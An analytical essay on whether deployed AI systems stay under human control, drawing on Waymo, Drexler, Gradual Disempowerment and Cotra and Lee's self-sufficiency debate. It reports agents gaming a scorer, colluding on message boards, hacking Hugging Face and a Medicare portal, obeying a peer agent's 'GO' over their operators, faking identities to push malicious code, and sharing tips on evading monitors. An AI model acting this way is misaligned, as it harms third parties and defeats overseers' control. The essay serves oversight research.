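The engineer's 50 workflows are close to Waymo's 43 vehicles per person, but how much attention he could give each one depends on how they ran. If all 50 ran at once, he had a little over a minute an hour for each. If they ran one after another, he could have followed every one closely. The number of decisions he made would be more informative. He would have made 50 during the port at one per workflow, or 500 at ten per workflow. At Cruise's rate of requests, a Waymo agent would make more than 500 decisions in a single shift. But neither measure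 accounts for how much depends on each decision. The agent's decisions would each concern one car at one junction, whereas the engineer's could affect everyone who runs Bun.

### Four readings of the claim

Whether it is true that a deployed system always has an operator depends on what counts as having one.

If having a human operator only means that a person made the system, every car and agent described here has one, even if its makers have stopped working on it.

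If the claim means that someone maintains the system, it has so far been true of any machine that has to last. Waymo's letter lists mechanics, electricians, depot staff and others, and describes the remote agents as a relatively small part of the workforce supporting the fleet.

The claim that deployed systems always have human operators is often false if it means that someone is watching while the system runs. A billing agent can run overnight with nobody watching it, and Waymo says its human agents do not monitor its cars. Zoox, by contrast, told Senator Markey that its staff monitor the fleet, although they don't take part in a car's decisions until its software sends a request. Motional's cars typically still operate with a human supervisor present, according to Markey's office.

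The claim might instead mean that a person could stop the system in time, which depends on how quickly the harm happens. A signal from a Waymo takes about 0.15 seconds to reach an agent in the United States, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels two metres. A reply takes "a matter of seconds", and in five seconds the same car travels 67 metres, so Waymo leaves collision avoidance to the car. Yet during the blackout the company directed its whole fleet to pull over and park. Its staff can keep a car off the road for the rest of the evening, but they can't stop it from hitting a cyclist two seconds from now. Similarly, the engineer can reject a bad repair in the morning if the agent waits for her approval, but not if it installs repairs immediately. If an agent does something that nobody sanctioned, the harm may be done before anyone notices.

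The claim that deployed systems always have human operators is true of all these systems only if "operators" means the people who make or maintain them. The third step of the argument, that a system cannot be separated from its operators, requires "operators" to mean people currently in control. A single car driving between requests refutes the claim that somebody is always watching. A defender could answer that the proper unit is the fleet, which has agents on duty day and night. That is true of the fleet, but it leaves open what each car can do without those agents.

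### Agents that nobody claims

An agent with no operator would be a stronger counterexample than an unwatched car. In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to Matplotlib, a free library for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it, and the agent published an article attacking him. At first nobody could tell who was running the agent, but Shambaugh says someone later came forward anonymously as its operator.

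The agent had an operator all along, though apparently not one who was paying close attention. This made little difference to Shambaugh at the time, because he had nobody to complain to and no way to have the agent stopped. Well-documented cases of an AI agent with no operator are hard to find, and such a case would be hard to prove, because outsiders can't tell a silent operator from one who has abandoned the agent.

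## Whether dependence on people gives people control

If every intelligent machine needs people, it may seem that people can always stop one. For example, the data centre that runs an agent needs technicians, and if they stay at home, the agent eventually stops. On this reasoning, the inseparability claim is reassuring, because no machine could escape human control while it still needed human work.

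There are good reasons to think that dependence on people gives people control. A machine that relies on people for power and repairs would damage itself by harming all of them. Many people could interrupt its supplies, so safety need not depend on one alert supervisor. Stopping a computer also takes much less knowledge than building one, since a technician can cut the power without knowing anything about language models.

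Control requires more than dependence. Somebody has to notice what the machine is doing, be able to withhold something it needs, and accept the consequences of withholding it, all before the harm is done.

### Harm through connected systems

In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, distinguishes an intelligence, which he calls a central system, from the peripheral systems through which it acts. Peripheral systems include weapons, laboratories and computer networks, as well as words, because words can move people to act. An intelligence with no peripheral systems would be like a patient with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move or speak. But an ordinary mind can do enormous harm through a powerful peripheral system. Stalin killed a million people in two years through the Soviet security apparatus, and Sotos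 remarks that he could not have done so in Switzerland.

The peripheral systems that could end civilisation already exist, and people control them. A superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than people in virtually every domain, would therefore join a list of parties who could already do the damage. Suppose there are N such parties, each with a probability P of ending civilisation in any given year. The median time until one of them does so, in years, is:

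T = ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P))

With 3,000 molecular biologists and a probability of one in a million each, T is 231 years, and adding one more party with the same probability shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, T is 23 years, and adding one more party shortens it by less than seven hours.

These small numbers depend on the newcomer being no more dangerous than a biologist. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which he equates to giving 50,000 more people the ability to do so. He thinks the world is more likely to have that many dangerous people than one murderous machine, and to have them sooner. But in his formula, adding that machine to the 3,000 biologists cuts the median from 231 years to about 13, so how little the machine matters depends on how many dangerous people there already are.

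Sotos concludes that money for safety should go first to guarding peripheral systems. He does not claim that people could switch a superintelligence off, and he sets aside its need for power and upkeep in a footnote. His argument still improves on the simple inference that dependence gives people control, because it focuses on particular connections, which have owners who can close them. He adds that even a brilliant machine would have to wait for physical things it lacked, such as billions of doses of a virus, and that people could use the delay to stop it. However, the owner of a connected system may have nothing to do with the machine's operator, and may not know that the machine has connected to it.

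### Services instead of one agent

Another reason for confidence is the form that AI could take. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that people can have superintelligent abilities without building a single superintelligent agent. He describes a world of AI services, each performing a task such as translation or engineering design. One service would develop new services. Agents would be one kind of product among others, and human goals would guide the whole system, with help from models that predict what people would approve of. People could guide and monitor AI research without taking part in its fastest steps, so their oversight need not slow it down.

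In such a world, dependence would give people a good deal of control. They would decide which tasks to request, and could use one service to check another. Drexler also argues that collusion among superintelligent systems is fragile and easily disrupted, although some conditions make collusion easier. He concedes that services would bring "ample risks". For example, they could help people build dangerous agents, and they would reduce the problem of controlling such agents but not solve it.

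Drexler presents the services model partly as a description of how AI is developing and partly as a recommendation. A company that builds persistent agents has ignored the recommendation, but that does not show it was bad advice. Events can, however, test one assumption that makes the model comforting, which is that a system given a narrow task will keep to that task.

### The attack on Hugging Face

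In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an accompanying technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the agents' conduct from 7 to 13 July. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

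| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another in an internal software service, and used it to reach the internet | A team at OpenAI saw some of this activity late in the month |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the service | On-call staff traced an alert to a security test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, added restrictions and resumed testing |
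| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and found exposed Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI did not detect the renewed activity |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 13–19 July | Turned to OpenAI's own internal systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
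| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to a research cluster | OpenAI received an alert, began stopping the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21–29 July | | OpenAI announced its involvement and shut down the main model and its relatives |

The agents had an operator throughout, since OpenAI's staff had started the tests and could stop them. Nobody at the company chose the attack, which OpenAI describes as an example of dangerous actions "that no human directed". Staff did choose to let an earlier test continue after the alert on 27 June. They could have stopped it and had some evidence that something was wrong, but they did not understand what the evidence meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.

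Each agent's task was to exploit a flaw in one piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. There were 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. According to METR, about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. They mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into accepting answers they got by cheating. They believed it would check their methods, but OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

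This counts against the idea that narrow tasks produce narrow behaviour. It also bears on Drexler's view of collusion. OpenAI's repairs in early July wiped out the first message board, but agents had built another by 8 July. Drexler could reply that the tests had the conditions that make collusion easy, since many of the agents ran on the same model and all shared a service. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, which made it very different from a bounded translation service.

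One exchange shows how an agent could lose track of who was in charge. An agent that wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems reasoned that its instructions did not cover this, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. Other agents refused to take part, and some called the activity unethical. The company's staff could have quickly said whether the agents had permission, but no agent asked them.

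### Learning of an incident afterwards

OpenAI took eight days from the start of the attack to notice related activity. In another case it took about eight weeks. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that the agent was looking for figures on government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. This is a routine task for a research service. The agent retrieved some data that was not public, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patient records.

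Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff found it the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public later that month, as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported.

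In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed those affected much sooner. He agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that the company had by then notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of unintended actions by its agents.

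The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a problem much faster. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious sequence, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

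AISI's staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, but had not told any agent to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond its task, but agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. AISI is unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Scientific American notes that the agents did not break out of AISI's test environment. They didn't need to, because it was open to the internet.

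On the morning of 28 July, a general security monitor flagged unusual data leaving one of the test machines. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

### What stopping required

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | UK tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | OpenAI staff running security tests | OpenAI, which ran the agent internally | AISI's testing team |
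| Had anyone chosen the act? | No, though staff had let an earlier test continue after an alert | No, the task was to find public statistics | No, though staff had chosen to allow internet access |
| Time before the operator noticed | 8 days from the start of the attack | About 8 weeks | Up to 3 days |
| What ended the activity | Many runs ended, then Hugging Face cut off access | No intervention reported | AISI stopped all the runs |

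The UK case is the best evidence for the reassuring inference that dependence gives people control. Once AISI's staff knew what was happening, they could stop it quickly, and the published accounts of the other two cases do not describe an agent preventing a shutdown either. These agents depended on their operators' computers, which gave the operators real power over them.

The operators could not use this power until they knew there was a problem. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days before OpenAI's alert. METR found that a large share of the agents' runs stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, but could not determine why. Hugging Face closed off the rest the next day. In August, OpenAI could only report the Medicare breach because it was too late to stop it.

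People who controlled the targets did better in two of the cases, which supports Sotos. Hugging Face cut off access to its systems without knowing whose agents were attacking, and the software maintainer rejected the code without controlling the agent that wrote it. But Services Australia owned the Medicare portal and noticed nothing. AISI also warns that the margin was narrow in several of its cases, because the outcome depended on a person's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

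Owners may also be unable to keep persistent agents away for long. Fortune (2026) reported that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a public wiki, where they exchanged advice on cheating and on hiding from human monitors. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and the activity stopped abruptly after visits from web addresses tied to the company. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that somebody at OpenAI stepped in.

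Ending an agent's run does not undo what the agent has done. OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. In the UK tests, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents used. An operator who stops an agent may therefore still have to find what it left behind, and later agents may find it before the operator does.

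The more valuable a system's work is, the more its operators lose by stopping it. After the incident, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models, kept its largest planned run on hold, and reported significant costs and delays to its research. A company can bear that for a few weeks. But suppose the software company's overnight agent has maintained its billing program for three years, and the engineers who understood the program have left. The agent still depends on the company for electricity, and managers could switch it off at any time, but they would have strong reasons not to because the company now needs the agent to send out its bills.

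### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how this mutual dependence can shift across a whole society, even if every AI system does as its owner asks. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. People have explicit means of control, such as votes and consumer choices, and institutions need human participation, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

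The second reason weakens as AI replaces human work. An employer who needs skilled workers must pay them enough to stay. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has an interest in their prosperity, and one that relies on human soldiers and officials has to consider whether they will obey. If AI systems do this work, citizens lose a source of bargaining power even if they can still vote.

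A government has much less reason to negotiate with strikers, however determined they are, when little of its revenue depends on people's work. Suppose taxes that depend on people's work provide 80% of a government's revenue. If a tenth of workers strike and that revenue falls in proportion, the government loses 8% of its total revenue. If taxes on AI companies' profits come to provide most of the revenue and the share from human work falls to 10%, the same strike costs the government 1%.

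Kulveit and colleagues think the losses would reinforce one another. Companies that gain wealth from AI could influence politicians, governments could write rules that favour those companies, and AI-made culture could change what people ask of both. Competition would make it hard for any one company or country to hold back. They warn that people could permanently lose their influence, even if no machine seizes power.

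The word "people" is also ambiguous in this argument. A data centre that will always need a thousand technicians depends on people, but that dependence gives some leverage to the technicians, perhaps more to whoever can replace them, and none to a shop assistant or a retired teacher. The inseparability claim could therefore remain true even if most people lost their influence over machines and the institutions that own them.

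### Objections to the gradual argument

Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, objected to the paper in a 2025 online discussion. He doubted this kind of failure was plausible if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its user intends. He argued that people could then ask their AI advisers what was happening and use their votes and property to prevent the failure. He worried more about a small group using obedient AI to seize power, which would call for different remedies.

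Kulveit's essay *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) replies to arguments of this kind by comparing them to a shell game, because the difficulty keeps moving. When someone asks how people will keep their income, the answer is that the state will redistribute wealth. When someone asks why the state would do so, the answer relies on some other institution, which AI may be changing too. This is a fair complaint about answers that consider one institution at a time. It does not fully answer Greenblatt, because good advisers could warn people about all the institutions together while people still had the power to act, though it is harder to say whether they would act on the warnings.

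In an earlier objection, Drexler argues that competition gives leaders little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems, since they can take advice and still decide for themselves. That may be true of presidents and chief executives, but Kulveit and colleagues are also concerned about everyone else. A president who makes every strategic decision could still stop needing the public's work.

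In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a slower change, in which AI spreads through the economy over decades and a growing share of human jobs consists of directing and overseeing it. If so, institutions would still need many people, and people would have time to adapt. The prediction could fail if AI could also do the overseeing, or if one person could oversee as much work as a thousand people did before.

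States funded by oil offer a historical comparison because they too can raise money without taxing much human work. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and did not find that reliance on oil or minerals made them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The comparison suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state loses one kind of dependence on its people. It is limited, however, because even an oil state needs human soldiers, teachers and civil servants.

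### What to make safe

Safety work can change the model, how people deploy it, or the institutions responsible for it. The incidents contain evidence for all three.

The UK tests suggest that the likelihood of unsanctioned actions depends partly on the model. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 involved such actions (about 21%), compared with one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3%) and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. These percentages are rough because there were few runs, and some influenced others through the accounts that agents left behind. But every model was allowed onto the internet, so internet access alone cannot explain why they behaved so differently. OpenAI is now training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

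How a model is deployed matters at least as much. When OpenAI repeated its security test with the standard instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. OpenAI also has software that monitors the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It had not used this software on the July tests, but it estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both figures come from OpenAI, which designed the checks knowing what had happened. AISI also plans to restrict internet access and monitor tests as they run, and argues that containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its limits.

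A better model or a better monitor would not have been enough if nobody acted on what the monitor found. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble in May and June, but the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not understand the significance of the message board. The company has since made clearer rules about who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In the Medicare case, most of the delay in informing Australia came before anyone at Services Australia had received an email. The Australian government is considering a law that would make companies report such incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome one.

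OpenAI eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe cases. Thirty minutes is a long time for agents that can act every few seconds. People would no longer make the final decision to shut a system down, but they would still exercise control by deciding in advance what should trigger a shutdown. They would also need to check that the procedure worked, and whoever did the checking would face Bainbridge's problem of the operator who rarely has to intervene.

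Preventing a gradual loss of human influence requires different safety work from making models obedient or easy to shut down. A perfectly obedient model could speed up the loss, because companies would have fewer reasons to keep people doing the work. An emergency shutdown would not help, because there might be no single moment at which something went wrong. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people retain, limiting how much AI systems gain, and strengthening the means by which people govern institutions. A government could begin by tracking how much of its revenue still depends on its citizens' work, and by giving people legal rights to an income and a say in public decisions, whether or not anyone needs their labour.

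## Whether the surrounding system could run without people

People now help supply the power, cooling and chips that an AI agent needs, but a chip works the same way whoever made it. So even if every machine must belong to a larger system, that system may not need to include people. Whether people will always be part of it depends on what other machines can do, and forecasters disagree by decades about when machines could take over this work.

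In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems and physical infrastructure that could keep making more copies of the AI indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She prefers this milestone to "artificial general intelligence", a term people use so loosely that some think it already exists. The milestone also matters for the risk of human extinction, because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would soon break down.

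### What the machines would have to do

To meet Cotra's definition, machines would have to take over at least the following work.

| Area | Work without people |
|---|---|
| Power | Keep power plants and the grid running, and build new plants as the population grows |
| Mining | Dig up high-purity quartz and other materials, and find substitutes when these run short |
| Chip making | Turn quartz into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips |
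| Robots and buildings | Build and repair the robots that do physical work and the buildings that house the chips |
| Unexpected faults | Deal with new problems, such as pollution from their own factories or a geomagnetic storm |

At first, the AI systems could rewrite their software to fit more copies of themselves on the same chips. Cotra expects those gains to run out, after which the systems would need more chips, and therefore more mines, factories and power plants.

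Cotra's definition depends on how AI is deployed as well as what it can do. Suppose companies had AI that could run power plants through robots but left the work to people. If those people died, the AI might not be able to build enough robots before the grid failed. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage. She expects companies to automate AI production as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years.

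In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra asks how much an industry's output would fall if all its workers stopped. So far, every major industry would lose 100% of its output. Tractors make farms far more productive, but without people they would sit idle. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which output would fall by less than 100%, "parity" for when losing the machines would slow the industry more than losing the people, and "supremacy" for when removing the people would raise output. Self-sufficiency requires slightly more than adequacy in AI production, since the machines would have to replace parts at least as fast as they wore out. An industry could also reach adequacy without anyone noticing, because nobody would hand it over to machines that could barely run it.

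### Two forecasts

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, thinks 20 years is the soonest it could plausibly happen. He puts the chance of it happening by then below 10%, his median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. They discuss the reasons for this gap in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation in the magazine Asterisk.

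Lee expects physical technology to spread slowly. Six years earlier, he had watched small robots deliver lunches at George Mason University and written that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship, the company behind them, has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere. He thinks the hardware needed no major breakthrough, and suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profit margins slowed their spread. This is useful evidence about a cheap service like lunch delivery, but it may apply less to chip making, where far more money is at stake.

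### Bodies and control

Companies already make humanoid robots by the thousand, but they are not very useful yet. Cotra thinks the main reason is poor control, as it was with self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make many existing robots useful. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate. Robots can dance, but they have trouble picking up an object without crushing it, because they lack the many touch sensors and fine movements of a human hand. Clara Collier, the moderator, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that engineers do not yet have the sensors to record what a robot would need to learn about touch. Others reply that robots can make up for this with different sensors, as self-driving cars do with lidar.

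Remote control can help separate the two explanations. If a person steering a robot can do a job the robot's software can't, the robot's body is good enough for that job. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s and have performed surgery by remote control. He also notes that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

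These examples support Cotra's view for a fair range of jobs. However, as Binder acknowledges, remote control was worth its cost only where a person could not be present, so it doesn't show that robots could do ordinary work cheaply. An amputee with a hook also has the rest of a human body, which a robot lacks. Lee concedes that crude hands might not matter much if robots were cheap and reliable, since engineers could redesign other machines to have bigger knobs.

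### Durability and repair

Lee is more worried about upkeep. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades and heal injuries such as a cut finger.

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. But suppose a motor in its elbow wears out every week, as in one of Lee's examples. The robot saves about $5,000 a week, so it loses money if each repair costs more than that. In a world without people, other robots would have to do the repairs, and a robot population that needed more than an hour of repair for every hour of work could not maintain itself.

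Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate if makers built good humanoids and doubled production every year. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably once production is growing, but he finds it hard to predict when robots will become reliable enough. He said that ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, and nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with all the relevant human abilities to hundreds of millions of affordable, easily repaired robots.

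### Humanoid robots in 2026

Production of humanoid robots is growing quickly, though analysts disagree about the numbers. World Journal's *China ships over 19,000 humanoid robots in first half* (2026) gives two global figures for the first half of 2026, nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC and 36,000 from Frost & Sullivan. IDC's figure is more than five times its figure for the first half of 2025. A third firm, Counterpoint Research, counted just over 22,000 and expected more than 50,000 for the whole year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026).

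IDC forecasts shipments of over 750,000 in 2030. Starting from 50,000 in 2026, that means doubling about once a year. If the doubling continued, makers would ship about 51 million robots in 2036 and would have shipped about 102 million since the start of 2026. How many of those were working at the end of 2036 would depend on how long each one lasted:

| Working life of a robot | Robots in service at the end of 2036 |
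|---|---|
| One week | About 1 million |
| One year | About 51 million |
| More than ten years | About 102 million |

Ten years of doubling is not a safe assumption, but the table shows why Lee cares about durability as much as output. Shipment figures don't measure how long robots run between failures.

Humanoid robot prices have fallen, which supports Cotra's view. Webtekno's *Record 432% rise in humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports, citing IDC data, that the average cost fell from $37,000 to $29,600, which is close to the price Binder assumes.

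*Global humanoid robot shipments pass 16,000 in Q3* (IT Home, 2026), a summary of Counterpoint's data, attributes most of the quarter's growth to robots that serve the public in parks, shops and similar places. The largest maker, Agibot, expected to have about 1,000 robots at Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. Some humanoids load machines or assemble parts, but Counterpoint describes their use in factories and warehouses as still at the proof-of-concept stage and expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027. It also notes that working around the clock in shops exposes reliability problems that laboratory tests miss. Greeting visitors at a theme park provides little evidence that a robot could do repairs such as replacing a transformer in a storm.

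### Knowledge in chip factories

Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving machines and textbooks, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine.

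Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating the work would be profitable, and that AI systems might be able to learn the rest by reading, experimenting and making mistakes. Lee questioned how profitable it would be. He suspects that chip factories have already automated most routine tasks and keep people mainly to fix machines, so replacing them might save wages without producing many more chips. Cotra answered that AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is preparing to make, and Collier added that efforts to build factories in America run short of trained workers. A company that could copy a Taiwanese technician's skill into software could open factories wherever it liked.

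This is a good argument that companies will try. Whether they succeed in time depends on how much of the knowledge they can record while the technicians are still there to demonstrate it. The second reply also involves a deadline, because the AI systems would have to relearn chip making before their own chips wore out.

If Lee is right about chip factories, a factory can be highly automated and still depend completely on people, because even if machines do 99% of the work, production stops when nobody can do the last 1%.

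### The long tail of physical tasks

A modern economy has many such leftover tasks. Lee mentions mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cables and crawling under buildings to connect them. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job with specialised machines, hire people for the rest and then expand the whole operation. He reasons that a robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and sturdier than a humanoid that can walk around. Collier raised the related problem that firms have less reason to automate the production of an obscure component than the production of chips, though the chips may depend on that component.

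Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle the remaining tasks. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but later models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time from very broad training. She thinks physical work will follow the same course, and that a robot trained broadly enough could attempt a task it had never seen. The comparison may be too hopeful, because language models had a vast supply of text to learn from and robots have no comparable record of physical work such as crawling under buildings. Still, language models show that engineers don't always have to automate tasks one by one.

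### Industrial closure

Engineers studied the same problem when they asked whether a factory could copy itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a 1980 NASA summer study that designed such a factory for the Moon. It would start from a 100-ton "seed". Robots would pave the ground and dig up soil, and other machines would extract useful elements, make parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. The team estimated that the seed could produce 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for one copy.

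Industrial closure is the share of its own inputs that a system can make. The NASA team distinguished closure of matter, energy and information. A factory that people control from Earth lacks information closure even if it makes every part. A closed factory would still take in sunlight and soil, so closure is different from isolation, a distinction biologists also make about organisms.

Whether a factory can reach full closure depends partly on how many new parts each part requires. Suppose a design has 1,000 kinds of part, and the machines that make them need, on average, m further kinds for every one they make. Those need m more each, and so on, so the total is:

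1,000 × (1 + m + m² + …) = 1,000 / (1 − m), if m is less than 1

The factory needs 2,000 kinds of part if m is 0.5 and 10,000 if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the number grows without limit. The team concluded that full closure was possible in theory, and noted that the world's industry already makes all its own machines, though people do the work. They did not know how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be.

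An older objection is that a machine that copies itself must contain a complete description of itself, which must contain a description of that description, and so on forever. The mathematician John von Neumann avoided this by having the machine follow instructions to build its offspring and then copy the instructions into it. His simplest version assumed a "sea" of ready-made parts, and the NASA team showed that such an assumption can leave the machine with almost nothing to build. For example, if the surroundings supplied robots that were complete except for a fuse, a robot that put in the fuse would have "reproduced".

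In practice, the last few per cent of closure are the hardest to achieve. Studies that the team reviewed found that some kinds of manufacturing in space could reach 90 to 96%. Earth would have to supply the rest, which engineers call "vitamin parts". These might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. They are light, so measuring closure by mass understates their importance. For an AI population, chips are the most important parts, and a system could be 99% closed by mass while still depending on people for every chip.

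The team also calculated how much lunar soil machines would have to process for each kilogram of output. More than 90% closure needed only 2 to 14 kilograms. Full closure needed much more, depending on how many chemical elements the design used:

| Materials in the design | Number of elements | Soil for full closure, per kilogram of output |
|---|---|---|
| The lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |
| An average of the materials people use | 28 | 1,631 kg |
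| The mix that US industry uses | 84 | 2,984 kg |

The team concluded that it might be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10% from Earth. The exact figures don't apply on Earth, where ores are richer than lunar soil, but the incentive Lee describes does. A company that can hire people for the hardest 1% has little reason to spend heavily to replace them.

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues are more optimistic in *Bootstrapping Space Industry*. Using a simple model, they estimate that 12 tonnes of equipment landed on the Moon over about 20 years could grow into a fully closed industry. People would control the first machines remotely, and the industry would make more of its own parts as it grew.

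### Why 99% closure is not independence

Suppose the lunar factories can make 99% of each new factory by mass, people send the remaining 1%, and the number of factories doubles every year. Each new factory weighs 100 tons, so it needs one ton from Earth.

| Year | Factories at the start of the year | Mass of new factories that year | Mass people must send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 tons | 1 ton |
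| 6 | 32 | 3,200 tons | 32 tons |
| 11 | 1,024 | 102,400 tons | 1,024 tons |

People's share stays at 1%, but the tonnage they send grows 1,024-fold in ten years. If they could send only one ton a year, the machines could add only one factory a year, and there would be 11 factories at the start of the eleventh year instead of 1,024. To keep doubling the number of factories on one ton a year, the machines would have to halve the imported share every year, to about 0.001% by the eleventh year.

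Binder thinks a few tasks that still need people would do little to slow growth. If people must still do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can move to that one, so production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. If production doubles every year, that would take a little over four years, and he expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then. He derives the yearly doubling from US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. His calculation assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost, and he says current systems are not close to that.

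Binder's reply is reasonable for an economy that still has people, if they can learn the remaining tasks and are willing to do them. But it does not apply to Cotra's definition, under which everyone has died. In that case, a single essential task that no machine can do or learn would eventually stop the whole system, however small its share of the work.

### Routes without humanoid robots

Cotra thinks AI could become self-sufficient without robots in factories. Very capable AI systems might design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, directing people and robots to do the laboratory research. In her January post, she imagines AI eventually running inside something like bacteria, which could reproduce within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. These would not need lithography machines or a mine in Chile.

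Lee compares the human body to a bird. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird does. Similarly, machines of steel and plastic may never heal as a finger does, and replacing people fully might require a different kind of technology that would take decades to develop. Still, he thinks that enough smart AI would probably find a way.

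Bacteria prove that small things can copy themselves from simple materials, but they don't show whether anyone could design a small self-copying machine that also runs an AI model, or how long the research would take. Cotra and Lee disagree about how fast AI far more intelligent than people could invent such technology, and current data on robots can't settle their disagreement.

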